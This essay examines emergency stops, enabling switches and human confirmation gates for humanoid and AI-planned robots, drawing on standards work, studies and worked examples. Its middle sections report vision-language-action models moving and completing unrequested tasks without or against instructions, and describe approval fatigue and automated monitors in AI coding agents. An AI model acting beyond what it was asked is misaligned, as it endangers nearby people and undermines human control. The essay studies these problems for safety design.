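In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of the robot-safety company FORT Robotics argues that a category 0 stop may increase the danger from a walking humanoid, because the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself under control. Bivans, who belongs to the American group that advises ISO on robot standards, wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause before using an emergency stop. His company has a commercial interest in more elaborate safety systems, but his point about falling follows from the mechanics.

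*Built for the Real World* recounts that Agility Robotics added an external safety controller to Digit, its humanoid for factories and warehouses, and that the robot fell over if it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also acts when the robot loses communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Agility did not consider this enough to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

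In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This makes engineering sense because a kneeling robot has less far to fall if it then loses power. The robot kneels when a person approaches, but a designer could use the same movement when somebody releases a switch.

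### A humanoid on a step

Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a 10-kilogram box down a single step while an operator holds a wireless enabling switch. The operator lets go of the switch while the robot's right foot is on the upper level, its left foot is in the air, and its weight is already moving forward over the edge.

| Response | What the robot does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Loses power at once | It falls down the step with the box |
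| Category 1, ending upright | Lands its left foot, brings the right foot down beside it, stands still and then loses power | It falls a moment later |
| Category 1, ending on its knees | Reaches the lower level, sets the box down, kneels and then loses power | It keeps moving for several seconds after the release |
| Category 2 | Reaches the lower level and stands with its motors on | It stays upright only while its balance control works |

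A category 1 stop is safe for this robot only if it ends in a pose the robot can hold without power. Kneeling is probably the best of the four responses when the floor below is clear.

But the operator may have let go because a child ran to the foot of the step. Every response in the table then brings the robot closer to the child. It would be better for the robot to shift its weight back onto the right foot, if it has not already leaned too far. The switch's signal is the same whether the operator saw a child, noticed that it was the wrong box, or dropped the switch, so the robot can't choose the right response from the signal alone and has to detect the child with its own sensors.

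A frightened person may either let go of a three-position switch or squeeze it hard, so their reaction is a poor guide to how urgent the danger is. This weakens the case for using a monitoring contact to distinguish the two off positions, so that letting go starts the slow, orderly exit and a hard squeeze starts the quickest possible stop.

The operator also needs to stand outside the area where the robot could fall. Prather and Keller sketch a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. When someone enters, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost motionless, posed to fall away from the person if somebody hits the emergency stop. They offer this as an illustration rather than a proposed rule. This approach would be harder to apply with people on both sides, and on a step the robot may not be able to control which way it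 falls.

### When the signal drops out

A person with a wired pendant must stay within its cable's length, which is impractical with a robot that walks around a building. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that Digit gained a wireless pendant with a built-in emergency stop in 2025.

As with remote-controlled parking, the robot must treat a lost connection as a release of the switch. A wireless enabling device therefore sends the robot a steady stream of short messages, often called a heartbeat, for as long as the person holds the switch. If the messages stop arriving, the robot stops, even if the person is still holding the switch.

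The designer then has to decide how long the robot should go without a message before it stops. Suppose the device sends 20 messages a second and one in a hundred gets lost at random. A robot that stops after two missing messages in a row will stop needlessly about seven times an hour. Waiting for three reduces that to about once in 14 hours, and waiting for four reduces it to about once in 1,400 hours. Each extra message delays the stop by 0.05 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres.

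This makes the problem look easier than it is, because radio losses tend to come in bursts. A robot that walks behind steel shelving may lose every message for several seconds, so a short delay would not prevent the stop. Stairwells, lifts and doorways with heavy doors often have poor coverage too, and they are bad places for a robot to stop. If a whole site depends on one transmitter, a fault there could stop every robot at once, wherever they are.

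A lost connection also prevents the operator from correcting what the robot does next. If the robot began to kneel onto somebody's foot after an ordinary release, the operator could still press an emergency stop on the same handset. They can't do that after losing the connection, so the robot has to detect the mistake with its own sensors.

A Chinese standard for humanoids requires a "minimum risk condition", under which a robot that loses contact with its control system must default to a safe state, for example by freezing or slowly lowering its arms (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Both examples suit a robot with two feet on the floor. A robot in mid-stride can't safely freeze, so the right response has to depend on the robot's posture when it loses contact.

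### The standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. According to the summary of the proposal in *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice from the British manufacturing trade association MTA, factories already use these robots but existing standards leave them out. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.

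ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. Its exclusions include robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid driven by remote control. It would apparently cover one that plans its own route while a person only permits the motion.

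It also leaves out the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids, some of which make an abrupt stop most dangerous. Nor does it cover homes and public places. A new edition of ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots, has reached its final draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Prather and Keller found that the existing 2014 edition calls for designers to minimise falling but does not deal with robots that balance themselves.

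By mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage, at which national members comment on the text before a wider vote and final approval. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. Prather estimated another 18 to 36 months from September 2025, according to Oitzman (2025), *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*. A second part, on installing the robots for particular tasks, will follow.

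Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and is helping to write it. Like IDEC with the enabling switch, Agility is shaping the rules for a product it sells, though few others have as much experience with humanoid robots in factories.

In the meantime, companies that deploy humanoids bear the risk of injury and damage from falls (Sipes, *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, 2026). China also has a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid robot standards by 2028, including some on safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

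The committee's hardest task may be deciding how reliable a controlled stop has to be. Performance Levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, which works well for a relay that either opens or sticks. Prather and Keller argue that balance is different, because a robot with no faulty parts can still fall if someone pushes it hard enough. They suggest measuring how often the robot keeps its balance under specified conditions, and note that no standard test for this exists yet.

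Suppose a humanoid stays upright in 999 of every 1,000 stops and an operator releases the switch once every two hours. The robot would fall about once in 2,000 hours of work, which is more than 1,000 times the failure rate that would have satisfied the draft standard for industrial arms.

### Planning the exit in advance

*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in Automation World, proposes that engineers define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot would have a planned way out of an action if somebody withdrew authorisation partway through.

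Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. If a hospital robot is carrying a meal to the wrong patient, nobody is in danger, so the robot has no reason to stop abruptly and can put the tray down on the nearest clear surface. If the tray is about to hit someone, the robot needs to respond differently.

Some machines already have planned ways to stop, such as a spring that closes a valve when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal also mentions PackML, which the OPC Foundation, an industrial software organisation, describes as a standard model of the states of automated machines. A packaging machine has only a few states, so engineers can check what it should do in each one. But a robot that plans its own actions may be doing something no engineer has reviewed.

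Nobody has all the information needed to choose a robot's exit, meaning the way it safely ends an action when permission is withdrawn. The manufacturer knows which poses are stable, the site's engineers know which doorways must stay clear, and the operator may know why permission ended. Only the robot can respond to where its feet and load are at the moment it has to stop. It might work for the engineers to approve a short list of exits, such as kneeling or setting down a load, and for the robot to pick from it. Before starting an action, the robot would also have to check that at least one of these exits would stay available throughout, and it would have to place any confirmation gates at natural pauses in the task.

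The list needs limits, because "finish the task" is also an exit. If a robot completed its thirty-second trip every time the operator released the switch, pressing the switch would amount to one-time approval instead of sustained permission. Engineers could prevent this by setting a maximum time and distance for each exit, and by including both when they decide how far away people must stand.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a system by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. This is a good test of ordinary operation, but it can miss brief dangers. If a robot is in a vulnerable position for 1% of its cycle, 100 random withdrawals have a 37% chance of missing it. About 300 would reduce that chance to 5%. Engineers should also withdraw authorisation at the moments when they expect stopping to be most dangerous, such as when a foot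 is leaving a step.

Relying on the software to stop the robot is a bigger difficulty, since the operator may have let go because the robot was behaving strangely. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake. On a fixed arm, a simple circuit can give the software a second to stop properly and cut the power if it fails, but cutting the power to a humanoid this way would make it fall over.

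Designers can reduce this dependence by separating the software that plans the task from the software that keeps the robot upright. Releasing the control would then disconnect the planner and switch to a simpler program that can only balance, set down the load and kneel. This protects people against a bad plan, but not against a fault in the balance control or in a sensor or motor it needs.

For those faults, the designer has to assume the robot will fall and find ways to make the fall less harmful. Prather and Keller suggest soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. Where the floor is flat, a designer can avoid most of the problem by mounting the robot's arms on a broad wheeled base that stays upright without power.

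## How should confirmation work for a robot that plans its own actions?

Many robots that plan their own actions run on two AI models. One plans the steps of a task, and the other turns those steps into movements, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. The second is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces commands for the joints.

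*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In November 2026 the company announced that humanoids using this kind of planner and a newer VLA had sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. It did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, according to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

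A robot that plans its own actions has few natural pauses in which a person could confirm an action. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the model's ability to reason about the next step while the robot carries out the current one as an advance. Requiring confirmation brings back a pause, so the designer has to decide where a pause is worth having.

### Where a gate could sit

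Suppose someone tells a robot to tidy the kitchen. The person could confirm the whole plan before it starts, or confirm a single step, such as moving a pan. Confirmation could also come between the vision-language-action model (VLA) and the motors, through a switch that allows movement only while the person holds it.

Asking a person to approve the plan before the robot starts interrupts them only once, but it shows them little detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error. "Move the pan to the sink" may be a sensible step even if the robot is about to grip the pan at the wrong angle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A robot's owner could easily make the same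 mistake.

People can still improve a plan before the robot acts. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), a researcher read a robot's plan for pouring water from a jug and asked for changes by voice until she was satisfied. The system had difficulty working out from video how to hold the jug. The pilot had one participant, who did each task once, so it shows that such a review is possible but not how many errors ordinary users would find.

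Asking a person to confirm every step gives them more detail but quickly becomes unworkable. If a five-minute task involved 200 decisions, the person would have to confirm one every 1.5 seconds. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate computers, recommends confirming a step when it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. For a robot, that might include lifting boiling water but not folding a towel.

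Of the three kinds of gate, a held switch between the VLA and the motors is the closest to an industrial enabling device. The person can stop a movement that looked harmless in the plan, but has to watch for as long as the movement lasts. A designer can also combine the gates, so that a person approves a plan once and then holds a switch during its dangerous part.

The industrial devices suggest six properties for such a gate. Applying them to robots that plan their own actions is an inference, and some need changing to suit these robots.

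### No motion by default

An enabling switch is off unless a person holds it, but current VLAs move even without instructions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLAs an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where they could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each VLA started from 200 slightly different arrangements of the objects. All six moved in every trial, and five of them each completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94% of their trials.

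Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the VLAs, and three completed unrequested tasks more often with it. Two of the VLAs also received impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese". Neither ever held still, and one completed some other task in 61% of trials and the other in 73%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every example pairs an instruction with a movement and none teaches the model to wait.

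A VLA that always produces a movement is in effect always sending a command, so pressing an enabling switch would start the robot immediately, as if the switch were a hold-to-run control. To avoid this, a gate should require both an approved step and a press, and hold the robot still if either is missing.

Confirmation should check more than whether the robot has received an instruction. Jang and colleagues considered a lock that blocks movement when the instruction is empty. This lock would let through "xxx", which led to about as many unrequested tasks as no instruction. It would also check only once, when the instruction arrived, after which the robot could act for minutes. They tested another check, which held the robot still if its first planned movements were nearly the same as those it would plan without an instruction. This worked for five of the six VLAs. With the sixth, it let through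 34% of the nonsense instructions and blocked 22% of the real ones.

All of these trials were simulated in the same kitchen layout, so the percentages may not apply to a robot in a home. But they are a good reason to have something outside the VLA enforce the default of no motion.

### A circuit the planner cannot operate

Keeping the enabling device separate from the motion controls, as on an industrial pendant, matters more when a model plans the robot's actions. Developers can let Gemini Robotics ER 2 call any function they define. If a person's confirmation is a message in the same software, a programming error or a malicious instruction might produce it when nobody has pressed the enabling device.

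The button should therefore act through a separate safety circuit, like the relay on the OpenPodcar2 research vehicle. But on a robot that has to balance, the circuit should disconnect only the planner.

The robot's own ability to detect people is useful as an extra layer of protection, but it is not a substitute. Google DeepMind's models can stop when a person enters their working area, though the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

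*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested a software gate for robots that share a space with people. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without it every such request went ahead. The experimenters generated the approvals at random, so the test shows that the gate worked but not whether a person would have made good decisions.

A separate circuit also can't guarantee that the person knows what they are approving, because the description on the screen usually comes from the planner. If the planner has misclassified a pan of boiling water as empty, the person will read about an empty pan. A designer could reduce this problem by having the person approve limits, such as an area, a top speed and a maximum time, as well as the description. The safety controller could then enforce those limits regardless of the plan. A scale in the gripper could also show that the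 pan is full.

### Fresh input after a stop

After an enabling switch cuts out, the technician must let go completely and press again before the robot can move. Some AI-controlled robots restart by themselves. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear.

A robot can reasonably restart automatically after stopping for a passer-by, because requiring a button press each time would soon annoy its owner. But if a person deliberately stopped the robot, it should not restart until a person permits it, because it may be unable to detect whether the problem is gone.

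Gemini Robotics ER 2 can correct itself when a step fails, which may mean doing something the person never approved. If the robot finds the sink full and decides to put the hot pan on the floor, the earlier approval should no longer count. An approval should also expire after a while, because a kitchen that was empty when the adult pressed the button may not be empty ten minutes later.

### Limited speed and force

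Autonomous robots may need to move even more slowly than robots run by technicians with pendants, because their supervisors may take longer to react. In the real-robot trials in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator watching a VLA-controlled arm stopped its failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong.

An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels half a metre in two seconds, but only about 13 centimetres in the 0.53 seconds that people took on average in Sugimoto's experiment. To travel only 13 centimetres in two seconds, the arm would have to move at less than 7 centimetres per second. The comparison is rough because the operator was stopping failed tasks rather than protecting anyone, and may have waited to see whether the robot would recover. It still suggests that designers should not use reaction times from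 experiments in which people knew exactly which movement would be wrong.

An automatic monitor did better on one of the tasks, recognising 8 of 11 failures at a stove with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. In a task with two cups, it caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first. A monitor like this could slow the robot or alert the person early, but somebody still has to be able to stop the robot when the monitor misses a failure.

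A gate should limit force as well, although neither limit makes boiling water safe to carry.

### Wedged buttons and standing permissions

Workers tape down buttons that get in their way, and users of AI agents can bypass approval prompts even more easily. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often this happens in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Its manual mode asks the user to approve commands as they come up. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned these checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

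A robot's designer can make it harder to wedge the confirmation button down by requiring a new press for each risky step and rejecting a button that was already down when the request appeared, as type III two-hand controls do. But an owner who is asked too often will still have a reason to get around the button, and will look for a setting that turns the requests off or hold the button down with a rubber band.

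A limited permission that lasts, such as letting the robot handle cold dishes for the rest of the day, would probably help. The owner then has a legitimate way to avoid pointless requests while keeping the check on boiling water. The special modes for working on a machine with its guard open serve a similar purpose.

### A say for everyone at risk

In a robot cell, each person inside the fence needs their own enabling switch. A home robot can't follow this rule literally, because it may share a room with a toddler, a sleeping grandparent or a guest who has never seen a robot.

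The underlying idea still applies if the designer separates permission to start an action from the ability to stop it. One adult might be able to start a risky action, but anyone in the room should be able to stop it by speaking, pressing a button on the robot or coming too close. For someone who can't do any of these reliably, the robot has to use its sensors, and an adult has to decide whether the action is acceptable with that person present. A small child can't consent to the risk, so the adult's approval shouldn't excuse a danger the robot could avoid by waiting.

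### Not knowing what comes next

A technician moving a robot arm with a pendant can tell immediately if it goes the wrong way, but the supervisor of an autonomous robot may not know which way it should go.

*Mirror Eyes* (2025) measured how long 33 people took to say "stop" when a robot made mistakes. To stop an action before it was complete, people had to work out what the robot was doing or intended to do, and then notice that this didn't match the goal. The technician has already done the first part by giving the command, but a supervisor has to do both while the robot is moving.

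A preview can help people judge a robot's plan before they confirm it. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), people predicted whether a robot's plan would succeed after watching either a video of the mapped scene or a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan. The simulation helped particularly with plans whose steps the robot could not perform in the given order. One plan had a one-armed robot pick up an object before opening the fridge. That order sounds fine to a person, who can open the door with the other hand, but the robot's only arm would already be holding the object.

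A simulation can only show what is in the planner's data. If the planner's map leaves out a child behind a table, the simulation will show empty floor there.

The person may also look carefully and still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found far more of the defects in some than in others. A robot's confirmation screen should therefore ask the person to check a particular fact, such as whether the path to the sink is clear, instead of whether the plan looks all right.

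### Long tasks and many robots

A person can hold a switch for half a minute, but not for an afternoon while a robot does housework. For most of a long task, the person will be doing something else, so the robot will need a way to get their attention.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested this with 20 people and a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area. Participants could place waypoints on a map to guide the robot when it got stuck. At the same time, they had to check whether it had correctly labelled the objects in its photographs. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by fixed rules (for example, when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds) and one with alerts from a system that had learned when human help was likely to be useful.

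| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned system did better with fewer interruptions, which supports confirming only selected steps. But more than a third of its alerts led to no useful help. The robot also ran conventional navigation software rather than a VLA, and the alerts were about a lack of progress, not danger. Participants said they mainly noticed problems when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over the same ground. A robot that carried the wrong pan in the wrong direction at normal speed would show none of these signs.

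A VLA can also request help when it is uncertain. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a system to do this using the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. This method is less likely to help when the model is confident but wrong, and the VLAs that carried on after an impossible instruction suggest that this could be common.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that expertise affected when and where people intervened in a robot's exploration, and that experts were more consistent about where they sent it. The robot's situation had a larger effect than expertise. The buyer of a home robot will usually be a novice, at least at first.

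One person may also have to supervise several robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the workload from trials in which a single robot learned tasks such as handling a test tube. In that task, an operator had to intervene for 42 of 1,365 seconds. At that rate, ten robots would take up about 31% of one operator's time. For the other three tasks, the figure for ten robots was between 8.5% and 24%.

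If the ten robots need help at random, a new request has roughly a one-in-four chance of arriving while the operator is helping another robot, even though the operator is busy less than a third of the time. This is acceptable if the waiting robot can stand still with a test tube, but much worse if it is already carrying something dangerous. The robot should therefore get confirmation before picking up a dangerous load.

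A held switch allows even less sharing of supervisors. A person could hold a switch for one robot in each hand but could hardly watch both robots, so each robot needs its own supervisor during a risky stretch, and companies will want to keep these stretches short.

Robots will need less human help as they improve. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which robots request human help when they detect a failure, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training. This makes it practical to give each operator more robots, but the operator then knows less about what each one is doing when it requests help.

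### When somebody else is at risk

Unlike a press operator, who protects their own hands by letting go of a button, a remote supervisor who stops a home robot protects somebody else. The supervisor may also be under pressure to keep a whole fleet working.

In the earlier example, a person for whom a miss was 50 times as bad as a needless stop caught 69% of the dangerous movements. A supervisor might weigh a miss as only 10 times as bad, because the injury would happen to a stranger and the delay counts against their own record. By the formula that Helander and colleagues used for deciding when to stop a robot, that supervisor would demand five times as much evidence before stopping it and would catch about 49%.

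These numbers are illustrative, and a conscientious supervisor may care a great deal about strangers. But a company can affect the result by not penalising needless stops and by giving people near the robot their own way to stop it.

### How often people approve what an AI agent asks

The largest body of evidence on how people confirm an AI system's actions comes from software. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

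The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

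An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify replacing most of its approval requests with the automated check in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

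Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the plan rejections were probably requests for a better design rather than objections to a danger. But users also have more reason to read a plan, because plans come up less often and cover something they care about.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. The agent also paused to ask for clarification more often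 than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have paused at the right moments.

### How far the software figures apply to robots

The exact percentages do not apply to robots. A software user reads a line of text that may be hard to understand, whereas someone standing next to a robot can see a boiling pan and a child. People are also more attentive to a physical danger in their own kitchen than to a command in a test environment. Both differences suggest people would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous robot actions.

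Other differences make robots harder to supervise. Claude Code waits for the user to read and approve a command before running it. A robot's action takes time, and an approval that was correct when given can be wrong a few seconds later. A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo, because they can include injuries such as scalds. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from AI agents were irreversible, which is why it can be sensible to let such an agent work and interrupt it later.

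The decline with repetition is the result most likely to carry over, because NIOSH saw something similar with foot switches on presses. It implies that a household robot should rarely ask for confirmation and that an automatic check should handle what it can, so that the person can concentrate on the few actions where they have information the robot lacks.

### Carrying boiling water past a child

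Suppose a wheeled home robot has to carry an open pan of boiling water four metres from the hob to the sink. At 0.25 metres per second, this takes 16 seconds. A three-year-old is playing three metres from the robot's path. An adult is in the kitchen, and another is in the next room.

With a one-time approval, the robot shows the adult the pan, the route and the time it will take, and waits for a press before lifting the pan. The adult might notice that the pan has no lid or that the route goes past the child. After the press, the adult can turn away. If the child runs towards the robot five seconds later, the situation is no longer the one the adult approved, and the adult can only shout or reach for an emergency stop.

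With a held switch, the robot carries the pan only while the adult keeps pressing. A child running at 2 metres per second would reach the robot's path in 1.5 seconds. If the adult lets go after 0.53 seconds and the robot takes half a second to stop without spilling, it stops before the child arrives. If the adult takes 1.42 seconds to let go, the slow response in Sugimoto's experiment, the child gets there while the robot is still moving.

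Stopping the robot does not remove the danger, because the child can still run into it and pull the pan down. The switch may help mainly by keeping an adult in the room with nothing to do but watch. The adult would naturally grab the child. If the switch is fixed to the worktop, they have to let go of it to do so, and the robot stops, just as a press stops when the operator reaches for the die. With a portable switch, they might pick up the child while still holding the switch in the middle position.

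In two-person confirmation, the second adult comes in and stands beside the child, and the robot moves only while both adults hold a switch. One adult can watch the pan while the other watches the child. If each would miss one danger in five and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. But their mistakes are likely to be related, because each may assume the other is watching, or both may be looking at the same thing.

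| Method | What it could catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time approval | The wrong pan, a missing lid, a route past the child | Anything that changes during the 16 seconds | A few seconds of one adult's attention |
| Held switch | The child starting to run, or water slopping over the rim | A sudden approach, or anything behind the adult's back | One adult for the whole trip, and some needless stops |
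| Two held switches | Something that only one of the adults can see | A danger that both overlook or each leaves to the other | Two adults for the whole trip, and more needless stops |

Slowing the robot helps less here than it does with an industrial arm, because the child covers most of the distance. At 0.1 metres per second the water would be less likely to spill, but the trip would take 40 seconds, giving the child more time to run in.

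The robot also has to recognise when the risky stretch begins. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This robot would travel about 24 centimetres in that time. A weight sensor in the gripper would be a better trigger for the gate, because it can detect the load before the pan leaves the hob.

A one-time approval is too weak by itself for this task, because the most serious danger can appear after the adult gives it. It would be sensible to add a held switch. The robot would ask whether the child is out of the kitchen, and then carry the pan only while the adult held the switch. If the adult let go, the robot would do something planned in advance, such as setting the pan down at the back of the nearest worktop. Holding a switch for sixteen seconds is reasonable when the robot is moving two litres of boiling water,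 provided that it doesn't require the same for every cup and plate.

A second adult, if available, could help more by taking the child out of the kitchen and closing the door than by holding another switch. The robot could also put a lid on the pan or leave the water on the hob until it cools.
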